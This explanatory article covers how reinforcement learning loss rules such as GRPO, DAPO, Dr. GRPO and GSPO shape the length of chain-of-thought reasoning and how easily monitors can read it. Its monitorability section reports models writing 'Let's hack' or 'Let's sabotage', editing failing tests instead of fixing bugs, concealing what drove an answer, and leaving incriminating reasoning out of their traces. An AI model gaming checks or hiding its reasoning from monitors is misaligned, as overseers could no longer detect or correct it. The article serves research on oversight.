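# How reinforcement learning objectives shape the length, structure and monitorability of chain-of-thought reasoning

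## How reinforcement learning trains written reasoning, and where length enters

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text a large language model writes while working on a task, before its final answer. For a maths problem, it may include a plan, a calculation, a check and a second attempt. The model writes this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. At first, people got this text by asking a model to think step by step. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to reason in writing, mostly with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

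The training objective is the formula that turns scores into adjustments to the model. It affects how long the chain of thought gets, what it contains, and how much a reader can learn from it about the model. Longer reasoning costs more money because every token takes computing time, but it often accompanies better answers. A well-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. Its responses grew steadily longer over the same run, although the reward contained nothing about length.

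### One training step

Each step of that run used 32 questions and 16 responses to each, for a total of 512. A response, or rollout, is one complete attempt, including both the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek scored the responses with simple rules. A maths answer had to appear in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the known solution, while code was checked with a compiler and a set of tests. Part of the reward also depended on whether the reasoning was between the right tags. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself, and it kept neural networks out of the scoring because, in its experience, models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs.

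The method that turned these scores into updates was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods usually train a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO takes the average score of the group instead. The advantage of a response measures how much better or worse it scored than the other responses to the same question:

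$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses in the group, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose that 4 of 16 responses to a problem are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one response is right, its advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. As a side effect, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never solves, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like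 Training*.

The advantages then go into a loss, a number that training tries to make smaller. Without some of its safeguards, the GRPO loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_G}{G}, \qquad \ell_i = -\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\, o_{i,<t})$$

Each response $i$ contributes one term, $\ell_i$, and the loss is the average of these terms. Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $q$ is the question and $n_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens. The token at position $t$ of response $i$ is $o_{i,t}$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before it. The probability that the model assigns to that token at that point is $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$. The loss falls when the response's tokens become more likely if $A_i$ is positive, or less likely if $A_i$ is negative. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 training steps.

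DeepSeek sampled 8,192 responses at a time and made 16 updates from them, so by the last update the model differed slightly from the one that had written them. The full GRPO objective therefore replaces the logarithm with a ratio, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. It clips this ratio, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Once the ratio has left a set band, say 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update, which removes the incentive to change the model too far on one batch.

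### One advantage for every token

The advantage $A_i$ in the loss has no token index $t$, so every token in a response shares the same value. If a response makes an arithmetic slip in its third line, corrects it in the twentieth and ends with the right answer, training reinforces the slip, the correction and the answer equally. If a response contains forty sound lines and one bad one and ends with the wrong answer, training discourages all of them. *DeepSeekMath* also tested scoring each reasoning step separately and got better results, but this requires a trained grader of the kind that DeepSeek later avoided.

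The factor $1/n_i$ makes length matter even when the reward doesn't depend on it, because it divides each response's advantage among its tokens. In the example above, correct responses of 200 and 2,000 tokens would both have an advantage of +1.73, but each token of the short response would get ten times the weight of a token in the long one. If both responses were wrong, each token of the long one would get a tenth of the penalty given to a token in the short one. Liu and colleagues concluded that this loss favours shorter correct responses and longer incorrect ones. Length still matters without the factor, since the 2,000-token response then contributes ten times as many terms to the sum.

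Some experimental evidence supports the idea that wrong answers drive the lengthening. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler training method and found that training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

DeepSeek attributed the growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses to the model's own adaptation, and pointed to reflection, checking and a sudden rise in the word "wait". Liu and colleagues argue that the loss may account for part of the growth. They ran the base model, before any reinforcement learning, on 500 maths questions and found that it already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait". They also found that more self-reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. The two explanations are compatible, because padding can't easily explain a fivefold rise in the AIME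 score, but a loss that penalises long wrong answers less will still tend to produce some padding.

### Four places where length enters

Several parts of reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning longer or shorter. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the common techniques of reinforcement learning for reasoning into seven families, and length plays a part in at least three: how the loss adds up tokens, which responses it leaves out, and what the reward contains. Leaving responses out covers two rather different practices, so it makes sense to count four places where length enters training.

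- The averaging rule. The loss can average within each response first, average over all tokens at once, or divide by a constant, and each rule weights long and short responses differently.
- The treatment of cut-off responses. Every run has a token limit, and a response that reaches it before stating an answer will normally fail the check. The developer can let that failure count, add a penalty for coming near the limit, or drop the response from the loss.
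- The reward. A term that depends on the number of tokens can make a short correct response worth more than a long correct one.
- The choice of responses to train on. A developer can sample many responses and keep only the short ones, and the model will learn brevity with no length term in either the reward or the loss.

Token limits matter more now that responses are longer. *DeepSeekMath* capped responses at 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started with a cap of 32,768 tokens and moved to 65,536 after 8,200 steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy and response length both jumped markedly at that point. A limit chosen to fit the hardware can therefore also shape the reasoning.

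The points where length enters also interact. A response that hits a 32,768-token limit and scores zero gets the same reward as any other wrong answer. But under the loss above, each of its tokens gets only a sixteenth of the push that a token in a 2,048-token wrong answer would get. Anyone who checked only the reward would miss this difference. Such interactions may be one reason published advice conflicts, though Liu, Liu and colleagues suspect differences in training data, starting models and experimental settings.

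### Reading the traces for oversight

People read chains of thought for oversight because a model's actions often do not reveal why it took them. A monitor, meaning a person or a second model that reads the first one's output, may find the reason stated explicitly in the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, cites misbehaving models whose reasoning contained phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Models can produce such statements when the reward depends only on the final answer, because training then puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look acceptable. In almost every setting that OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than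 with actions and final outputs alone.

Monitorability, faithfulness and legibility are easy to confuse. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can tell a given property of the model's behaviour from what it sees. If a coding model writes that it will edit the failing test instead of fixing the bug, and a monitor flags the cheating, the trace was monitorable for cheating. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor's capability as well as the text. Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. A model that picks option C because the prompt hinted at it, then writes a textbook derivation that omits the hint, has produced an unfaithful trace. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, which is hard to follow for someone who reads only English, even if every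 step is sound and honestly reported.

A trace can have one of these properties and lack another. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) counts a trace as legible even if its reasoning is confused or gives the reader no information about the final output. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that a trace can also help a monitor without being a faithful explanation. For example, if a model writes that it has found the answer key and then gives a derivation it didn't use, the derivation is unfaithful, but a monitor can tell from the remark alone where the answer came from. Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to establish because no one can yet fully interpret the internal computation that the text should match.

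*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the trace omits the relevant information, the trace contains it but is hard to follow, or the monitor misjudges a clear trace. A better monitor can correct the misjudgements and perhaps follow some of the unclear traces, but it cannot recover information the model never wrote. Pressure to write less could plausibly cause such omissions.

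Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect the relevant reasoning to appear in the text. The first, necessity, comes from the Transformer architecture that nearly all leading models use. The computation for each token passes up through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. A sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore run through the chain of thought. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to reason in writing even on tasks they could do without it. This reason is weaker, and Korbak and colleagues say that a length penalty, among other things, might lead a model to skip important steps. Necessity has limits too, since the text may contain the harmless part of the reasoning and leave out the incriminating part. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can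 Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) has since shown monitoring failing on tasks where the model needed its chain of thought.

Korbak and colleagues describe monitorability as a "fragile" opportunity that depends on developers' decisions. More reinforcement learning may let the text drift away from readable language. Direct pressure on the reasoning, such as training it to be shorter, may make it a worse guide to how the model reaches its decisions. Training on final outputs can also affect the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both, and new architectures may not need written reasoning at all. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when training and releasing models, for instance by going back to an earlier version if monitorability falls during training. They think a small loss of monitorability could be worth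 accepting if supervising the reasoning made a model much better aligned.

Evidence since then has increasingly supported their worry. In December 2025 OpenAI listed limits on reasoning length among the ways reinforcement learning could harm monitorability, but found no material decline over two of its large training runs. Nine months later OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found similar concerns in recent reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although Google DeepMind still describes its newest model's reasoning as legible and informative. The overview doesn't explain the decline. Press reports that Davies and Bearman cite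 suggest the cause is the model's architecture, a "looped" transformer that can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

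## Averaging the loss over responses, over tokens, or by a constant

GRPO, as DeepSeek introduced it, averages the loss over the tokens within each response and then across responses. Two papers in March 2025 criticised this rule and proposed different replacements. DAPO (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, averages over all tokens at once. Liu and colleagues divide by a constant instead and call their version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". The choice determines how much a long response counts relative to a short one, and whether a wrong answer is penalised less when it is long.

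### The three formulas

Let $S_i$ be the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in response $i$:

$$S_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\, o_{i,<t})$$

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so $S_i$ is also the log-probability of the response as a whole. As before, $A_i$ is the advantage, $n_i$ the length and $G$ the group size. Without clipping, the three losses are

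$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i S_i}{n_i}, \qquad L_{\text{tok}} = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i S_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} n_i}, \qquad L_{\text{const}} = -\frac{1}{G\,C}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i S_i$$

Sequence averaging, the original GRPO rule, divides the sum of each response's token losses by the response's length, so every response counts equally. Token averaging, the DAPO rule, sums the losses of all tokens in the group and divides by their number, so every token counts equally. Constant normalisation, the Dr. GRPO rule, divides the sum by a fixed number $C$, such as the token limit. This is a one-line change in code, and Liu and colleagues note that other constants also work because they only change the size of the gradient.

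Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, to remove the difficulty bias described earlier. This is separate from the change to loss averaging, but most comparisons of GRPO with Dr. GRPO make both changes at once, so they don't isolate the effect of either.

### One group under each rule

In this example, a group contains two correct responses of 200 tokens each and two wrong responses of 800 tokens each to the same question, for a total of 2,000 tokens. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. The constant $C$ is 1,000.

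Under sequence averaging, each token in a correct response has a weight of 1/(4 × 200), or 1/800, and each token in a wrong response has a weight of 1/(4 × 800), or 1/3200. Token averaging gives every token 1/2000. Constant normalisation gives every token 1/(4 × 1,000), or 1/4000. Summing these weights over the 400 tokens in the correct pair and the 1,600 in the wrong pair gives the totals in the last two columns.

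| Rule | Each token, correct response | Each token, wrong response | Correct pair in total | Wrong pair in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | 1/800 | 1/3200 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Token averaging | 1/2000 | 1/2000 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Constant normalisation | 1/4000 | 1/4000 | 1/10 | 2/5 |

(Without the standard deviation, the advantages in Dr. GRPO would be +0.5 and −0.5. The example keeps them at ±1 so that only the averaging differs.)

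Sequence averaging gives the correct and wrong pairs equal weight. The same is true of the correct and wrong responses in any group, however many answers are right, because the advantages add up to zero and the lengths cancel out. Under the other two rules, the wrong pair has four times the weight of the correct pair because its responses are four times as long. If the correct responses had been longer, they would have had more weight than the wrong ones.

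These totals set an upper limit on how far each pair can move the model. The gradients of different tokens can partly cancel, so an 800-token response need not have four times the effect of a 200-token one.

Within this group, token averaging and constant normalisation differ only by a factor of two, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate. When a batch contains several questions, the choice also affects how much weight tokens from one question get relative to another. Suppose a second, harder question produces responses five times as long, of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. Token averaging within each group gives its tokens a weight of 1/10,000, a fifth of the weight for tokens on the easier question. Constant normalisation gives tokens on both questions a weight of 1/4,000. Some training code avoids the difference between questions by averaging over all tokens in the batch, which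 gives every token a weight of 1/12,000.

Under token averaging, the penalty per token also falls slightly as a wrong response gets longer. If one of the wrong responses in the first group grew from 800 to 1,600 tokens, the group would have 2,800 tokens, and the weight of each token would fall from 1/2000 to 1/2800. The effect is much smaller in a batch of several thousand responses, where one response hardly changes the total. Under sequence averaging, the same growth would halve the weight of that response's tokens, from 1/3200 to 1/6400, whatever the size of the batch, while dividing by a constant would leave their weight unchanged.

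### Why sequence averaging favours long wrong answers

In the example all wrong answers have the same length, which hides the length bias that Liu and colleagues pointed out. If one of the wrong responses had instead ended after 200 tokens, each of its tokens would have a weight of 1/800, against 1/3200 for each token in an 800-token wrong response. Because the token log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the response, training would push down the short wrong response four times as hard as the long one. Over many steps, long responses would make up a growing share of the wrong answers. Averaging over tokens or dividing by a constant gives two responses with the same advantage in the same group the same push, whatever their lengths.

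Liu and colleagues also argue from the theory of policy gradients, the family of methods to which GRPO belongs. The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, and the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward of a response $o$ to question $q$, and $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward on that question. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the expected result, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own responses. The length of the response appears nowhere in this formula. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither the length nor the standard deviation belongs in the loss. Constant normalisation without the standard deviation follows this gradient up to a fixed factor.

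The same formula shows what sequence averaging optimises instead. On a given question, and again up to a factor, its updates follow the gradient of

$$J_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-b}{n}\right]$$

with $b$ held at the current average reward. A correct response is then worth $(1-b)/n$ and a wrong one $-b/n$. If the model solves a question half the time, a wrong answer of 200 tokens costs 0.0025 and a wrong answer of 800 tokens costs about 0.0006. Correct answers of those lengths earn the same amounts. The baseline is no longer harmless either, because $b/n$ depends on the response. On questions the model never solves, $b$ is zero and so is every advantage, which means that the pressure comes from questions it solves some of the time.

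*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same argument about the division, but calls the effect in plain GRPO "not very significant" because correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to each step. The table shows that balance. The balance doesn't remove the pressure on length, though, since correct responses can get shorter while wrong ones get longer. It could explain why a curve of average length shows less of the effect than separate curves for correct and wrong responses would.

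Dividing the loss by response length predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization, the method that GRPO adapts, and found that all of them did this even though the published objective doesn't. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where developers pack text into fixed-length blocks, so averaging over a block means dividing by a constant. In reinforcement learning, the same code divides by the response length, which the model can influence.

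### DAPO's complaint about long responses

Yu and colleagues object to the same division for a different reason. They worry that it gives tokens in long responses too little influence on what the model learns.

Sequence averaging gives every response equal weight, so each token in a long response counts for less. A correct 8,000-token solution to a hard problem may contain useful habits, such as checking a result or backing out of a dead end, but each of its tokens has a fortieth of the weight of a token in a correct 200-token solution. The model therefore learns slowly from the long solutions that this kind of training aims to produce. Yu and colleagues also saw that excessively long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, and that the small penalty per token did too little to discourage them. They report that both response length and entropy (how widely the model spreads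 its probability over possible next tokens) rose to an unhealthy degree under sequence averaging. With token averaging, a pattern that raises or lowers the reward is encouraged or discouraged as strongly in a long response as in a short one.

Slow learning from long solutions should keep reasoning shorter, while weak penalties for long failures should let it grow. Yu and colleagues observed growth, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' prediction for wrong answers.

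This affects how useful a longer chain of thought is to a monitor. If part of the extra length is repetition in failed attempts, the monitor has more to read but may not learn more about what the model is doing. Neither paper tested this, since both measured accuracy and length but not monitorability.

### Evidence from training runs

Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, with questions from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. With both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO avoided this runaway growth. As the formulas predict, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter on five maths benchmarks, while accuracy held up.

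"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" also compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B after extra pretraining on mathematics. GRPO raised accuracy and length together, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length. But the two methods also differ in their use of the standard deviation, which affects how much hard and easy questions count, and hard questions tend to have longer answers. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the effect comes from the averaging rule. The models were also very small by current standards.

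*DAPO* gives a more direct test, on a larger model. Yu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B and added their techniques one at a time, measuring accuracy on the 2024 AIME as an average over 32 attempts. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Three other changes, two of them for responses near or over the token limit, brought it to 41%. Token averaging then raised it to 42%, and finally, discarding questions whose sampled responses were all correct or all wrong raised it to 50%. They acknowledge that token averaging added little accuracy, but say it made training more stable and growth in length healthier.

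A gain of one point is too small to mean much. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, evaluated one 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on the same exam, and four averages over 32 attempts each differed by up to 1.35 points. The results in *DAPO* may also understate the benefit of token averaging, because Yu and colleagues added it after their reward already included a penalty for overlong responses, which discourages some of the same behaviour.

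Liu, Liu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of sequence and token averaging in *Tricks or Traps?*, holding the rest of the training procedure fixed. They trained the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the "aligned" version, which Alibaba had already trained further to follow instructions and reason. Each step used 128 questions with eight responses per question, each up to about 8,000 tokens long. The training sets ranged from grade-school arithmetic to difficult mathematics, and the researchers tested the trained models on six sets of maths problems.

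On the base model, token averaging learned faster, reached a higher peak and was more robust, especially with hard training questions. On the aligned model, sequence averaging learned faster and reached higher final accuracy on most datasets. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the aligned model already reasons well and consistently, so giving every token equal weight is unnecessary or even harmful. They recommend token averaging for base models and sequence averaging for instruction-tuned ones.

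I would be cautious about the second half of that advice.

 

Reinforcement learning improved the aligned models by only about two percentage points in these experiments, so the two rules had little room to differ. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, and Liu, Liu and colleagues warn that other families may behave differently. Their explanation is also hard to check, because they report accuracy for this comparison but not the lengths of correct and wrong answers. The aligned models wrote longer responses from the start. If their wrong answers were much longer than their correct ones, token averaging would have devoted most of each update to making wrong answers less likely, as in the worked example, which could explain the result equally well. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, also found that neither rule is always better, and relate the outcome to how much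 response lengths vary and how far correct and wrong answers differ in length.

### Learning from correct or wrong answers alone

If sequence averaging shortens correct answers and lengthens wrong ones, a model that learns only from its wrong answers should write longer answers than one that learns only from its correct answers. *RL in Name Only?* reported that adding wrong answers to the training produced longer outputs, and attributed this to the division by length. Wrong answers might lengthen outputs for other reasons, however, and an experiment by Mu and colleagues helps to distinguish between the explanations.

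They trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For each question they sampled responses and computed advantages as usual, then dropped either the correct or the wrong responses before the update. Responses were limited to 8,192 tokens in training. They then tested each model with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. A model that needs long responses to reach its answers loses more under the tighter limit, so the drop in score indirectly measures length.

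On the 2024 AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 5.26 points under the tighter limit after learning from wrong answers only, and 3.75 after learning from correct ones only. The larger model lost 3.91 and 1.30 points, respectively. Both models lost more after learning from wrong answers, as expected from the length bias. Mu and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the smaller model with Liu and colleagues' corrected loss.

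| Training of the 1.5B model | AIME 2024, up to 32,768 tokens | AIME 2024, up to 8,192 tokens | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers only, standard GRPO | 34.95 | 29.69 | 5.26 |
| Correct answers only, standard GRPO | 34.01 | 30.26 | 3.75 |
| Wrong answers only, bias removed | 33.18 | 28.28 | 4.90 |
| Correct answers only, bias removed | 33.65 | 29.95 | 3.70 |

Without the division by length, the gap between the two kinds of training shrank only from 1.51 to 1.20 points. On a second competition set, AMC 2023, it shrank from 2.35 to 1.68, so most of the difference remained on both. Mu and colleagues' explanation is that learning from wrong answers lowers the probability of bad responses without concentrating probability on good ones, which leaves the model's behaviour more varied. Such a model might well take longer to reach an answer. The evidence is indirect, since a score measured under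 a token limit can fall for reasons other than average length, but it suggests that correcting the averaging rule won't remove all the lengthening that comes from wrong answers.

The averaging rule also changes how much a model learns from correct answers relative to wrong ones, so the experiment is relevant to accuracy too. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on correct answers alone reduced the AIME score from 55.31 to 49.17, while training on wrong answers alone left it almost unchanged at 54.90. On four tests outside the training domain, training on wrong answers alone raised the average from 59.84 to 64.67, about as much as training on both. A rule that gives long wrong answers most of the weight is therefore not obviously harmful. However, Mu and colleagues removed either the correct or the wrong answers entirely, which is a more drastic change than the four-to-one ratio in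 the example.

### Which rule is biased

Published accounts differ on which averaging rule makes responses grow. In the practitioner's guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) blames token averaging and recommends sequence averaging when responses get longer while accuracy stays flat. Liu and colleagues blame sequence averaging for the same symptom.

Verma's first reason is that a long response has more tokens and so has more influence on the update. This is correct, since token averaging gives the wrong pair four-fifths of the weight in the worked example. The second reason is that a long wrong answer's penalty is spread thinly over many tokens. That happens under sequence averaging, where a token in the 800-token wrong answer has a quarter of the weight of a token in the 200-token correct one. Under token averaging, both tokens have a weight of 1/2000.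 Verma identifies the thin penalty as the bias that Dr. GRPO removes, but Dr. GRPO removes it by dropping the division by response length, which sequence averaging would bring back.

Some of the confusion comes from terminology. In an earlier chapter of the guide, Verma describes the diluted penalty as Liu and colleagues do, and warns that "token-level loss" can mean different things in different papers and libraries. Verma suggests that the DAPO loss may differ from the "token mean" setting in training software. Yet the guide's formula for that setting divides the total loss over all tokens by the number of tokens, which is the DAPO rule applied to a whole batch. Descriptions of software defaults also differ. In March 2025 Liu and colleagues listed verl, a widely used training library, among those that normalised by response length, while Huang and colleagues describe token averaging as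 its default in 2026. One has to check what the code divides by to know which rule a run used.

"Bias" also has two meanings in this debate. Liu and colleagues call a loss biased if its expected gradient differs from the gradient of the expected reward. By that standard, sequence averaging is biased, constant normalisation is not, and token averaging is nearly unbiased when the batch is large. Others call a rule biased if it gives long responses more total weight than short ones, which makes token averaging and constant normalisation biased but not sequence averaging. None of the three satisfies both standards when response lengths differ, because weighting every token equally gives longer responses more total weight.

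Whether responses get longer on average depends on the data as well as the averaging rule. When the loss is divided by a constant, or averaged over the tokens in a large batch, length changes mainly because it correlates with reward. If wrong answers are longer, as in the example, making them less likely tends to shorten responses. If long solutions earn more reward on hard problems, responses tend to lengthen. The growth under token averaging that worries Verma can therefore occur because longer responses earn more reward, although growth without any gain in accuracy would need another explanation. Verma reports no experiment that changes only the averaging rule.

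In *Falcon Perception-HD*, Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026) trained an object detection model that lists the objects in an image one after another, so the best responses for crowded scenes are long. A good response can exceed 30,000 tokens, and a less complete one may be a tenth as long. Chaybouti and colleagues argue that sequence averaging would discourage the model from listing more objects, so they divide the loss by a constant instead. The model's score on very crowded scenes rose from 72.3 to 80.5 after reinforcement learning, but they did not compare averaging rules, so the contribution of the constant is unknown.

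This argument holds for responses that score above the group's average, among which sequence averaging favours the shorter ones. When a short list scores below average, dividing by length instead pushes the model away from short lists, because each token of a poor 3,000-token list would get ten times the weight of a token in a good 30,000-token list. The net effect depends on how scores correlate with length within each group.

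For the same reason, average response length is a poor guide to which rule to use. If correct answers are getting longer without any gain in accuracy, sequence averaging would favour the shorter correct ones. If wrong answers are getting longer, it would weaken the penalty on them. Separate length curves for correct and wrong answers, like the one Liu and colleagues plotted for wrong answers, can distinguish these cases.

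## Later averaging rules and sequence-level clipping

Sequence averaging penalises the tokens of long wrong answers too lightly, while token averaging gives most of the weight to longer responses, whether they are correct or wrong. From mid-2025, researchers tried to fix one problem without reintroducing the other. Some changed the weights, and others changed the clipping. Clipping can matter more, because a response it removes from the update has no weight under any averaging rule.

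### GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

Alibaba's Qwen team addressed a different problem, which was that GRPO training of large models sometimes collapsed and could not be restarted. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the collapses to the probability ratio that GRPO computes for each token. The ratio is meant to correct for changes in the model since it wrote the response. This kind of correction works on average over many samples, but each position supplies only one token, so the ratio mostly adds noise, which builds up over long responses. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small subset of their subnetworks, called experts. In one 48-layer model, about 10% of the experts used for a given response changed after a single update.

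Their method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), uses one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/n_i}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote response $o_i$, and $n_i$ is the response's length. The exponent makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios, which keeps it in a similar range for short and long responses. Training then maximises

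$$J_{\text{GSPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

GSPO clips whole responses. Because $s_i$ is an average, it changes very little, so Zheng and colleagues set the clipping range to 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for their GRPO baseline. A correct response of 1,000 tokens is clipped once it has become about 1.5 times as likely as when the model wrote it. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO, yet it learned faster with the same amount of compute.

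GSPO's clipping may matter more than its use of the ratio as a weight. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with a version that kept the clipping but dropped this weight, and the two learning curves mostly overlapped. One drawback, as *HISPO* (2026) points out, is that GSPO treats the entire reasoning trace as one unit, without distinguishing between its segments. GSPO has nevertheless remained in use. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models with it, and *ACLArena* (2026) used it at every stage of training its AI agents.

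GSPO did not remove the length bias. The exponent $1/n_i$ in the ratio comes down as a factor when one takes the gradient, so each response's contribution is

$$\frac{1}{G}\,s_iA_i\,\frac{1}{n_i}\,\nabla_\theta S_i$$

where $S_i$ is the log-probability of the response, as before. With $s_i$ so close to 1, this is sequence averaging again.

### The case that clipping shortens responses

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, by researchers at the Chinese company Meituan, argues that GSPO makes the length bias stronger than it was in GRPO. In GRPO, correct and wrong responses have equal total weight, which limits the bias. GSPO clips whole responses, which can upset that balance. Developers usually set the upper limit on the ratio further from 1 than the lower limit, a practice called clip-higher that DAPO introduced. A correct response is dropped when its ratio rises above the upper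 limit, and a wrong one when its ratio falls below the nearer lower limit, so clipping removes more wrong responses. Correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones.

The proposed correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length:

$$J_{\text{LUSPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} n_i\,\min\big(s_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

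The factor $n_i$ cancels the $1/n_i$ in the gradient and leaves $s_iA_i\nabla_\theta S_i/G$. That is constant normalisation, the Dr. GRPO rule, combined with GSPO's clipping. (The advantages still contain the division by the standard deviation.)

The Meituan team trained two text models with each method, allowing responses of up to 32,768 tokens. Response length and the share of correct answers both rose faster during training with LUSPO. On the validation questions, the LUSPO models' responses were 1.5 to 1.6 times as long.

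| Model and method | Mean length in tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6 | 76.3 |

These runs compare LUSPO with GSPO only. The evidence that GSPO is worse than GRPO comes from a single vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. When only the loss changed, the model's responses grew longer under GRPO and kept getting shorter under GSPO. LUSPO prevented this collapse in length and averaged 45.6 on six benchmarks, against 44.0 for GRPO and 43.6 for GSPO, though it scored lowest of the three on one benchmark.

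The effect on length looks real, but the explanation for it is less certain. The Meituan team does not report how many correct and wrong responses the clipping removed. Its clipping band was also more than six times as wide as the original GSPO band, so clipping should have removed fewer responses.

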